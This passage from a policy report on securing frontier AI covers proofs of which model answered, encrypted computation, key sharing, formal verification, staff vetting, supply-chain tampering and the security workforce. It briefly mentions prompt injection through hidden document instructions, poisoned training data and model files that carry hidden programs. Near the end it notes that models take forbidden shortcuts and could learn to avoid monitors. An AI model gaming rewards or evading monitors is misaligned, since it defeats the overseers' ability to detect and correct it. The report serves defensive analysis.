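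Rounding is still a problem. Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that each rounding step has one correct result. Solberg's version predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals in tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

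A developer that wants to prove which model produced its answers also has to serve the whole-number version of that model to its customers. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary serving software matched FlashProve's version at every position. If two versions disagree on 8% of tokens, and each disagreement is independent of the others, they will agree throughout a 100-token reply only about once in 4,000 replies. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that a developer secretly switched models.

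A valid proof may also cover less than a customer expects. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default proves only one token of a reply. It does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

Few customers would pay 72 times the normal price for every answer, but an auditor can request proofs for a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7–9% to the computing time. If a different model wrote 1% of the answers, an auditor who checked 500 randomly chosen answers would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that the other model wrote. The developer would have to record all its answers before it learned which ones the auditor had picked.

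Other methods need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that follows sampled paths through the model. Checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds, and producing one takes a tiny fraction of the 388 seconds that an earlier zero-knowledge system needed for a model with 7 billion parameters. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer who keeps the model secret could not hand out many proofs.

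### Why ordinary engineers cannot build these proofs

Small mistakes in a proof system can make it worthless. Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion, because graphics cards handle numbers this size quickly. Remainders wrap around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A dishonest developer could use this to pass off a wrong number as correct. Solberg therefore had to show that no number could grow large enough to wrap around at any step of the model. In one of his tests, raising a single limit from 14 to 15 would have let a forged result through.

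Proofs can also leak the information they are meant to protect. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so a developer that published one proof a minute would expose them in about 13 days. He therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public. An experienced network engineer would be unlikely to notice either of these dangers, and normal software tests would not reveal them.

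### Proofs about training

For a treaty, proofs about training would be more useful than proofs about individual answers, but they are much harder to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a sample of 512 tokens takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that speed, proving a full training run of 10 trillion tokens for the larger model would take about 80,000 years. Even if thousands of machines shared the work, it would take decades, so inspectors could use such proofs only for spot checks.

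*AViD Workshop 2026*, a conference report from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions groups that are trying to prove other facts, such as how much computing power a developer used for training. Such proofs would help inspectors account for a cluster's computing power, but inspectors would still need power meters, taps and informants to find undeclared work.

### Computing on encrypted data

An outside tester may want to hide some questions from the developer, because they contain dangerous biology or because the developer could train its model to pass. The developer does not want the tester to see the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in one testing arrangement. The staff expect this to matter most for tests of hacking ability and tests by governments.

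Confidential computing can provide this privacy if both sides trust the chip. Homomorphic encryption provides it even if they don't, because a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without the key.

Suppose the secret key is 101. To encrypt 3, the tester adds a random multiple of 101, for example 7 × 101, and gets 710. To encrypt 4, it adds 5 × 101 and gets 509. The developer's server multiplies 710 by 509 and returns 361,390. The tester divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 12, which is 3 × 4. If the server adds the two encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 7, which is 3 + 4.

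An attacker could easily break this toy version, so real schemes also add a little random noise to each number. The noise grows with every multiplication and would eventually make the answer unrecoverable, so the server has to regularly run a computationally intensive procedure to reduce it. The server can also only add and multiply, so a cryptographer has to replace the model's other functions with approximations that keep its answers accurate.

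Current fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) systems handle only fairly small models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a 128-token input, roughly one paragraph. The largest model tested in *Cachemir* (2026) was the same size. A model with a trillion parameters would be 125 times larger, and adding hardware does not always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran slower on eight graphics cards than on four because the links between the cards could not transfer data fast enough.

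Encryption also does not show that the server used the right model. A developer could run the tester's encrypted questions on a safer model, and the answers would still decrypt normally. Ruling this out would also require a proof of which model ran, adding to the computation that encryption already needs.

Multi-party computation splits each secret into random shares and gives them to different computers. Suppose the developer has the number 6 and the tester has 4. The developer gives 50 to one computer and −44 to another, and the tester gives them −9 and 13. Each computer adds the two numbers it holds, and the results, 41 and −31, add up to 10. Neither computer has seen the 6 or the 4, and the secrets stay safe as long as the computers do not pool their shares.

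Addition is easy in such a system, but the computers have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead. If a model with 100 layers needs ten exchanges per layer, and each exchange between continents takes 0.15 seconds, the computers spend 150 seconds waiting for every token. Two rival states would therefore have to put their computers close together, and each would have to guard its own from the other.

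For frontier models, both methods are still research projects. They are more practical for small calculations, such as comparing two secret lists or adding up test scores.

### Sharing a key among rivals

Sharing a key takes much less computation because the work does not depend on the size of the model. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) to three people, one each. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 7 where *x* is zero. One person alone cannot, because a line through a single point could give any possible key. Real systems use remainders, as Sable does, and can require any number of people to cooperate.

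A developer could split a cryptographic key among several people so that no single executive could unlock the model weights. Under a treaty, two states could each hold part of the key that releases results from a shared computer. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and a shared key could make their approval technically necessary.

When rival states share the key to a model's weights, the difficult part is agreeing on how to create and use it. Anyone who splits a key into shares knows the whole key, so the states need a procedure that creates the shares without anyone ever holding all of it. They also have to decide what happens if one side loses its share or refuses to cooperate. If both states must agree, either can block every decision, but if any two of three parties are enough, one state and the third party can overrule the other state. A shared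 key also doesn't protect the weights once they are unlocked and in use.

Cryptographers already know how to solve most of the mathematical problems here. A good specialist could design such a system for a developer fairly quickly, and others could copy the design.

### What formal verification can cover

A sound cryptographic method can still fail if the program that implements it has a flaw. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try, whereas formal verification covers every possible input.

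The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a small operating system core that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its code, about 8,700 lines, met its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, of which about 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into methods and tools that others could reuse.

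At that rate, proving a billion lines of code would take about 2.3 million person-years. Nobody could verify all of a frontier AI developer's software this way, but a data centre has some small parts that everything else depends on.

| Component | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Device that caps outgoing data | It never sends more than the permitted number of bits per second | Whether a second cable leads out of the building, or a thief hides signals in the timing of messages |
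| Software that admits programs to an enclave | It runs only programs with a valid signature | Whether a signed program leaks the weights |
| Monitoring chip for inspectors | It records every sample and releases only the agreed result | Whether the factory built the chip to this design |

Proofs are especially useful between rival states, because each state can use its own software to check a finished proof step by step and does not have to trust the people who wrote it. Both states would still have to agree on the specification. Baker and colleagues want open, highly vetted designs for the security features in AI chips, and a proof could be part of the vetting.

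Every proof also rests on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the chip, worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but not the one about the hardware. Similarly, a perfect proof of Intel's security software would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack if the proof had assumed that nobody could monitor the memory bus.

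FlashProve shows how a proof can fail to cover the program that people use. Its developers wrote proofs about the method in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test, but the proofs cover only the slow one. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, Lean proofs and working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

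### Can AI systems write the proofs?

AI systems now do part of this work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the cryptography company Succinct used Anthropic's model Claude to write Lean proofs for VEIL, a new method that depended on 30 pages of arguments no outside expert had reviewed. Dalal considered the result strong evidence that the main theorems followed from their assumptions, but not a substitute for a thorough review. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude also produced the improvements behind FlashProve by finding new uses for known cryptographic tools. Succinct and Anthropic both benefit from impressive results, although outsiders can at least run the published FlashProve proofs through a checker.

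AI systems can attack cryptography too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports two new attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects systems in use, but designers of a treaty system that has to last for decades would want to test it against such attacks before deploying it.

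AI systems are unusually well suited to formal verification, because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof no matter how convincing it looks. If AI could cut the effort for a project like seL4 from 20 person-years to one, many more components would be worth verifying. These examples do not show that AI can do this. VEIL's theorems are about a mathematical method, whereas a proof about a device in a data centre would also have to account for interrupts, timing and hardware faults.

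The checker does not test whether the theorem states the right requirement. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a boundary device never exceeds its limit, but the specification exempts maintenance mode. An AI system could write a valid proof for a device that is always in maintenance mode. Someone has to notice the exemption, know how an attacker might exploit it, and rewrite the requirement in precise logic.

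If proofs took less work to produce, people who can write and review specifications would therefore become more important. They need enough logic to read a formal statement and enough security experience to see what is missing from it. Many of today's proof writers already do this work, so their jobs may change more than their numbers. Nevo suggests that the US research agency DARPA should fund a programme for frontier AI, with methods that organisations without formal verification experts can use. This could reduce the number of proof writers each developer needs, but somebody would still have to decide what the proofs should cover.

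### Are these specialists scarce?

Cryptography and formal verification are rare skills in the wider workforce, and learning either at research level usually takes years. But there is little evidence that AI security projects are failing for lack of them. Neither Chaver nor 80,000 Hours puts them among the main shortages. 80,000 Hours does value cryptographers for checking where AI outputs come from, and it thinks formal verification experts could do a lot of good in research.

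Neither source gives a headcount for these specialisms. Chaver estimates that 120 to 150 people work on securing AI-written code, but that includes automated testing, code review and simulated attacks as well as formal verification. The number who prove software correct for frontier AI developers could be a small fraction of that.

The recent proof systems suggest that AI developers can borrow cryptographers from other industries. StarkWare and Succinct build proof systems mainly for blockchains, and their staff could apply much the same mathematics to language models. Sable has only one named author, yet it is about as fast as Anthropic's system. Since everyone can reuse a published method, a few strong teams may be able to do most of the research.

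Companies will need more people to turn the prototypes into dependable products. FlashProve's public code is an unmaintained research project, according to Ticong, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services. Until developers deploy such systems, there will be few jobs running them.

A treaty could change this quickly, because each state would want its own cryptographers and formal verification specialists to examine every protocol and specification.

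## Who can defend against spies, insiders and tampered supplies?

Air gaps, tamper-resistant chips and cryptographic proofs mostly protect a model from people without authorised access, and do much less against an engineer whose job requires access to the weights. An air gap also cannot keep out a component that someone altered before delivery, because the developer's own staff carry it inside. And a company cannot tell how well its defences would withstand a foreign intelligence service if only ordinary testers have attacked them. Addressing these weaknesses takes people who vet and monitor staff, people who examine suppliers and deliveries, and people who can attack a company the way a state would.

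### Five levels of trust

A spy can steal a developer's files without hacking if an employee is willing to copy them. The attacks listed in Nevo include bribing employees, extorting them, and getting an agent hired. To make this harder, Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every position at a developer one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 covers ordinary office access, and SenL-5 covers custodians, who handle the model weights directly.

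Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may legally consult. Each level has all the obligations of the one below, plus more.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
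| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Reporting travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Someone could run up a gambling debt or have a relative threatened between checks, so monitoring has to be continuous. Much of this work isn't technical. According to the US government guidance on which the standard builds, some insider crimes follow a pattern of resentment and conflict with colleagues, which a manager may notice but which won't appear in a network log. The insider-threat team therefore includes lawyers and personnel staff as well as security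 engineers.

Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian. Anyone who isn't SenL-5 staff, including visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort to enter the most secure rooms. Two authorised people must be present in those rooms at all times.

If each custodian had an independent 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, the chance that both members of a pair did would be 0.01%. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two custodians to conspire. The second person is more likely to approve a request without understanding it than to be part of a conspiracy, so both need enough technical knowledge to spot a dangerous request.

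This means the rule requires a lot of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person in a room around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, and keeping two there takes more than eight. Covering holidays and illness takes more people still, as does escorting the technicians who come to replace the hardware that fails in the building every day.

### Can a company vet its own staff?

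Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. A company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name. Lying on a government clearance form is a crime, while the usual penalty for lying to an employer is losing the job.

A company cannot simply apply for clearances for all its staff. A US agency has to sponsor each applicant, who must need classified information for official duties, as RAND explains in its work on government vetting. Most researchers who train commercial models have no such need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers could take on classified contracts, arrange for the government to share information, or seek a new law. Nevo wants two federal agencies to develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, and cites the rules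 for nuclear power as a precedent.

Government help would improve vetting but not make it reliable. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. A developer that could use the government's full vetting process would still need to limit what any one person can do.

### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding carried out the best-documented recent theft by an AI company employee without hacking, because his job as a Google software engineer gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres. He joined Google in 2019, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded files from its network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 1,000 files, and they presented more than 2,000 pages at his trial. The material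 described Google's AI chips, the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card.

While still at Google, Ding was looking for business in China. A start-up there offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about the offer or the company, and that he had an intern use his identity card to make it look as if he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

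In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the theft convictions stood because stealing trade secrets is a crime whether or not a foreign state is involved. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

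A background check in 2019 would probably not have prevented this, since the uploads began three years later. The SL5 Standard's rules on second jobs and foreign contacts would have required Ding to report his plans, but he could have lied. A door that checks more than a card would have made the trick with the intern harder. The simplest remedy might have been to stop employees from copying confidential files to personal accounts, which ordinary security engineers know how to do. The case is good evidence that insiders steal valuable AI technology, but it only weakly suggests that developers lack rare counter-espionage experts.

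This case is also weak evidence of how common such thefts are, because Google detected and reported it. An agent working for a skilled intelligence service would try to leave fewer traces, and companies may settle other cases privately.

### What vetting and monitoring cost the staff

The most thorough vetting and monitoring would expose much of an employee's private life to the employer, including travel, friendships abroad and perhaps debts. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible under California's laws on privacy and background checks or Illinois's law on biometric data. California matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Nevo suggests that screening may need exceptions to employment law. Such exceptions would take rights away from people who have done nothing wrong, so they are easier to justify for a few dozen custodians than for everyone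 in the company. The five levels limit this problem by reserving the most intrusive measures for the fewest people.

Most people a monitoring system flags will be innocent, because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and the system flags 90% of the spies and 1% of everyone else. It will flag nine spies and about 100 innocent people. If investigators pay extra attention to one nationality, a disproportionate share of those innocent people will belong to it, and spies of other nationalities will escape notice more easily.

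Many AI researchers at US companies were born abroad, and even neutral screening can put them at a disadvantage. A US company can easily check an address in Ohio but may find no records of ten years spent in Chengdu or Lagos, and might refuse access for that reason. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out equivalent screening standards for people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. Government investigators have at least some rules on this. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, forbids unlawful discrimination and requires investigators to treat people with fairness and dignity.

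Unfair treatment can also weaken security. An employee whose parents live under an authoritarian government could be extorted. If the company treats such employees as suspects, they have good reason to hide threats it needs to know about. Nevo wants clear procedures for staff to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches, and possibly special protection for key people. Whoever runs such a programme has to be good at winning trust as well as catching spies. The Ding ruling is also a reason for caution, because his dealings with Chinese companies did not prove that he was working for the Chinese state.

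### Supplies altered before delivery

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), updated their joint guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) also provides the full text, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The table combines its advice with the checks that Thiergart and colleagues require, and adds some likely blind spots.

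| Supply | How an attacker could alter it | What checks can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Changing the design or the manufacturing | Counterfeits, wrong materials, abnormal electrical behaviour | A small extra circuit that does nothing during the test |
| Firmware | Changing it at the manufacturer or in transit | Versions without a valid signature | Malicious code that the manufacturer signed unknowingly |
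| Software and model files | Adding code to a library or a shared model | Known malware, files changed after publication | New kinds of malware, code added before publication |
| Training data | Planting text in public sources | Obvious errors, familiar attacks | A few documents that look harmless |

Many of these checks compare a product with a reference copy or a signature, so they fail if an attacker altered the product before that copy or signature was made. For example, a developer can calculate a file's checksum, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the publisher gives. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but NCSC-NZ warns that it doesn't show whether anyone changed the file before publication.

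In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so people tend to notice it. Code that waits for a signal and then copies a password could stay hidden much longer.

Some file formats for sharing models can contain programs as well as weights, and a hidden program may run as soon as someone loads the file, before anyone uses the model. Research from 2025 found that people were still uploading such files to popular platforms without security checks flagging them. Formats that can hold only weights prevent this attack and, according to the guidance, rarely have significant disadvantages. Ordinary engineers can therefore deal with part of the supply-chain problem by using these formats.

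Poisoned data is harder to defend against. The guidance recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until it has been tested, but notes that poisoning is hard to detect in large and complex datasets. It also suggests training several models on different data and looking for one that behaves differently. That could work for a spam filter, but few developers would spend $200 million training a second frontier model for comparison. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to record which version of a detector screened each dataset, so they can repeat the check when detectors improve. A later check might reveal an attack, but the model would already have learned from the data.

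For hardware, the guidance mostly advises organisations to protect AI systems like any other technology, with signed firmware and separate management networks. That is reasonable for a company worried about criminals, but Thiergart and colleagues are concerned about attacks by states. They warn that a backdoor added to a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. They want developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

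Testing a random sample can easily miss small-scale tampering, just as it can when checking a training run. A developer that tests 300 of 20,000 accelerators with a perfect method has about a 95% chance of detecting tampering if 200 chips have been altered, but only a 1.5% chance if one has. A state that knows where a particular server will go may need to alter only that server.

Developers can also try to buy from better-protected sources. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip manufacturing, but private companies can use it only if they have government contracts. The supply-chain map that Nevo wants from the government would include shipping routes and handling, to show where someone could tamper with a delivery. He also suggests a strategic reserve of critical components, like the one for oil. Components from the reserve could replace a suspect batch, but AI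 chips go out of date much faster than oil.

### Why commercial testers cannot imitate a state

Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to lead realistic test attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would exploit secret software flaws, break into buildings and deceive staff. Some tests would start with an employee's login, to see how much damage a rogue insider could do. Companies would have to fix the most serious weaknesses quickly.

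Nevo says commercial testers cannot reproduce the techniques of state operations, but he doesn't explain why. The law is probably a large part of the reason. A developer can let testers attack its own network, but it can't authorize them to break into its internet provider or a chip supplier's factory. Testers also can't blackmail a technician or spend five years placing an agent inside a supplier. Intelligence agencies may do all of this to foreign targets, and can keep the access for later operations.

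Testers also have far less time and money than an SL5 attacker. Five testers working for six weeks put in about 0.6 person-years. If the attacker's 1,000 people work for two years, they put in 2,000 person-years, roughly 3,500 times as much. They can also use the state's stock of zero-days.

A company can partly make up for this by assuming that an attacker has already got past some of its defences. It can give commercial testers an administrator's password, or let them plant a device in a server, and see whether the remaining defences stop them. This tests those defences well, but it cannot show how easily a state would have got that far.

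Government teams also have limits. A quarterly exercise can't include an operation that takes years. An agency that uses a secret flaw in a test has to tell the company how to fix it and can then no longer rely on that flaw for spying, so it may keep its best tools out of the tests. The agencies would also learn how to break into the country's leading AI companies, which would make foreign customers nervous and give the government a power it could misuse. An independent body could decide who sees the test results, but its members would need security clearances and enough technical knowledge to understand them.

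### What counterintelligence adds

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. A company sees only what happens to its own staff and systems. If the same false recruiter writes to one engineer at each of three developers, each company sees one odd message, but a counterintelligence agency that hears about all three can recognise a campaign. The agency may also know from its own spying that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a particular supplier.

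Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to collect information specifically about threats to AI systems, and to send companies regular reports and emergency warnings. Some of this would be classified, so he also wants key people in the industry to get security clearances faster. Even a cleared security chief might have to tell colleagues to stop using a supplier without being allowed to say why. The programme also depends on agencies sharing what they know, which they may not do if they need to protect a source.

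### Where these specialists work

Many people who know how to vet staff against espionage work for governments as background investigators, counterintelligence officers or officials who decide on security clearances. Others run security offices at defence contractors and nuclear plants. Many probably stay because their jobs are secure and they feel a sense of public duty. If they move to an AI company, they bring their judgement but lose access to the government files and legal powers their work depends on.

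There is very little evidence that developers cannot find personnel security specialists. 80,000 Hours does not name personnel security among the acute shortages, and Thiergart and colleagues worry more about limits on what a private company can find out than about a lack of investigators. Developers may mainly lack the authority to investigate people. If so, training more vetting specialists would help less than a law or an agreement with the government that provides that authority.

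Supply-chain specialists are more spread out. Software companies employ many people who can check libraries and suppliers. People who can detect deliberate changes to a chip are more likely to work for chipmakers, defence contractors, specialist laboratories and intelligence agencies, and secrecy rules may prevent some of them from using what they know elsewhere. The evidence of a shortage is again very weak, though a little stronger for those who inspect chips, only because their skills overlap with hardware security.

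People who have carried out state-level attacks work in intelligence agencies, military cyber units, their contractors and a few private firms. They can legally do this work only with a government's authority, which is a strong reason to stay. Those who leave cannot take the secret tools with them or speak freely about their methods. But pay is a reason to leave, since 80,000 Hours says government jobs pay less than other AI security roles and frontier companies pay a lot.

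The evidence of scarcity is somewhat better for these skills. 80,000 Hours and Chaver both value people who have them, and 80,000 Hours adds that very few firms work on defending systems against states. This is moderate evidence that few people do this work for AI developers, but it does not show that jobs go unfilled. Government agencies do not publish how many skilled attackers they employ, so outsiders cannot tell whether too few such people exist or whether agencies have them but lack permission to lend them.

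## Can the wider security workforce, or AI systems, fill the gaps?

A developer that cannot hire an experienced specialist could retrain someone from the much larger general security workforce, move its own engineers into security, or give part of the work to AI systems. How much this helps depends on whether funding or skills are lacking. Retraining does little good if nobody will pay for the work. If the skill takes ten years to learn, more funding will not help much at first.

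### What the general surveys count

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 people, most of them security leaders. When they had to choose, 60% said their bigger problem was a lack of the right skills, and 40% said too few staff. A year earlier, the gap was four percentage points. Posts for experts with at least 15 years' experience were the hardest to fill, at 27%, compared with 4% for entry-level posts. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer.

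SANS sells security training, so it benefits if employers blame a lack of skills. Its finding that senior people are scarce is more useful here. MATS Research and 80,000 Hours describe a similar shortage, but both belong to a small community that shares funders and ideas, whereas SANS asked employers in more than 20 industries.

The second survey suggests the general shortage is easing. *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) surveyed 400 people who hire, train or manage technical staff. In February 2026, 40% said their organisation had too few people in cybersecurity and compliance, down from 54% a year earlier. But 57% reported a gap, sometimes a minor one, in "AI security and risk management".

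In both surveys, AI security mostly means protecting an ordinary company that uses AI. Gerosa and colleagues are concerned about AI agents that send emails, query databases and follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. The SANS Institute cites a chat app that exposed 300 million private messages. Someone who prevents such leaks does useful work and learns how to limit what an AI agent can reach, but may never handle a frontier model's weights, test a chip or face a foreign intelligence service.

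The job title "AI security engineer" can therefore make supply look larger than it is. In March 2026, SANS's head of research found more than 2,500 adverts for AI security engineers, about 20 times the number of people Chaver counted working on her five neglected problems. If even a tenth of those posts had involved protecting models from state attackers, they would have outnumbered all her contributors.

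### Why companies buy too little protection

Nevo argues that the market will not produce enough security by itself, because an AI company suffers only a fraction of the harm that theft or sabotage could cause. Suppose a defence costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a theft by one percentage point. If the theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the defence is worth $10 million to the company and $510 million to society as a whole. A company that counts only its own losses will not buy the defence or advertise for people to build it.

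Competition makes this worse. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may release its models later or have less money for training. Each company might accept the delay or the smaller training budget if its rivals had to do the same, but none wants to be the first to accept them.

This argument is consistent with developers buying some security. Nearly half of their adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board listed security skills, and developers have good commercial reasons to keep out criminals and competitors. The gap should be largest at SL4 and SL5, where protection costs most and much of the benefit goes to other people.

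Regulation can change what employers hire for. In the SANS Institute survey, 95% of organisations said rules affected their hiring, up from 40% in 2025. The jump is so large that a change in the question or the sample may explain part of it. The rule they named most often was NIS2, a European law with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. A law that required frontier developers to withstand state attackers would probably create many security jobs that the market does not.

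### Are people, employers or money missing?

Outside the AI companies, a shortage of employers may matter more than a shortage of people, because often no organisation exists to build what policy researchers propose. Chaver suggests setting up a non-profit to develop technology and give it away, a consultancy to build prototypes to order, or a start-up to sell finished products. She likes start-ups because they have to persuade customers to use what they make. But today's customers may want much less security than SL5, so a start-up that follows demand could build products that fall short of it.

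Part of the difficulty is circular. Engineers with good jobs at cloud companies cannot apply to an organisation that does not exist, and a founder will struggle to start one without them.

Money to get started seems to be available. Coefficient Giving offers grants for changing careers or founding an organisation, and 80,000 Hours lists several other funders and programmes for founders. These offers don't show how many good applicants the funders turn away. Grantmakers who understand the subject are hard to hire, which could leave money unspent.

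Employing specialists is a small part of the cost of a large project. A few wealthy donors could pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. But Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars. If one cost $20 billion, employing those specialists for a year would account for 0.25% of that. The missing employer for these facilities, and for inspecting another state's chips, is probably a government.

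AI developers have posts and money, so experience is more likely to be their bottleneck. Good candidates may also be too busy to prepare for a move. In the SANS Institute survey, 60% named workload as the greatest barrier to training, and only 24% of organisations offered a clear career path in security. A developer that hires experienced people from elsewhere may leave a hospital or an electricity company less protected. Losing a few hundred generalists would hardly affect the whole workforce, but losses could be serious in a small specialism such as chip security.

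### Who should learn what?

According to 80,000 Hours, few people have both deep security experience and a real understanding of how modern AI systems work. Suppose an AI agent opens a file of passwords while repairing a failing program. A security engineer sees at once that the agent should never have been able to open the file. An AI engineer may know that models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts when training rewards only the result, and that punishing the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm could teach it to avoid the monitor. A good defence uses both kinds of knowledge, and a team can combine them only if its members understand each other well enough to ask the right questions.

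80,000 Hours claims that most people find it easier to add AI knowledge to a security background than the reverse, because learning to see a system as an attacker would takes long practice. AI specialists without this background sometimes reinvent ideas that security engineers have long used.

The available training is designed around this belief. Experienced security staff can attend a week-long bootcamp on AI security, take a course on AI risk, or join a research fellowship run by Anthropic or by Heron, which advises on security careers. Beginners can apply to general AI safety fellowships such as MATS. 80,000 Hours does not describe any of these programmes as training in data-centre or chip security, the areas where it says demand is highest. The existence of a bootcamp also doesn't prove that a week of teaching is enough to make a network engineer useful, though it may be.

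A proper test would follow security engineers who learn AI and AI engineers who learn security, and compare their work after a year. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from ordinary companies, which prefer to retrain existing staff. Gerosa and colleagues report that 57% of companies respond to skill gaps by training existing staff and 49% by hiring. New hires take 53% longer to become productive, and 28% leave within six months. Existing staff have an advantage mainly because they already know the company's systems.

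At a frontier developer, this advantage may favour retraining AI and infrastructure engineers in security, the opposite of the route 80,000 Hours recommends. Most people who know how the developer's training cluster works are such engineers. Teaching them security could be quicker than teaching an outsider how the cluster works, at least for work inside it. Chaver seems to allow for this, since she includes engineers with deep experience of AI infrastructure in her list of missing people and doesn't require them to have a security background.

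The claim by 80,000 Hours is therefore plausible for roles such as threat analysis, red-teaming and network defence, where the attacker's perspective matters most, but less convincing for work that depends on the details of a training run. Neither route quickly produces people who can design tamper-resistant chips.

### Moving engineers inside a company

In August 2026, soon after the summer's AI break-ins, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If a company can reassign that many people at once, its earlier shortage came at least partly from its own priorities. The group was larger than Chaver's total count of contributors, but she counted only people who advance the methods, and many of the 150 will have done more routine work.

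Product engineers can do a lot of this work well, such as removing unnecessary permissions, replacing old login systems and fixing known faults in their own code. Security teams often find such problems faster than other teams fix them, so extra engineers help even if they have little security training. But the total also includes reliability and privacy. A programmer who used to build chatbot features is also unlikely to know how to inspect firmware or recognise a recruited spy.

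The company also builds fewer new products while its engineers secure old ones, and a rival that leaves its own engineers where they are may gain an advantage. Because of this competitive pressure, which Nevo describes, the company may send its engineers back once the alarm has passed.

### Calling up specialists in a crisis

Governments could also borrow specialists when they need them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that in the United States most of the relevant experts work outside government, and that even the faster ways of hiring them usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance normally takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Many AI experts in America are not citizens, so they can't get a clearance.

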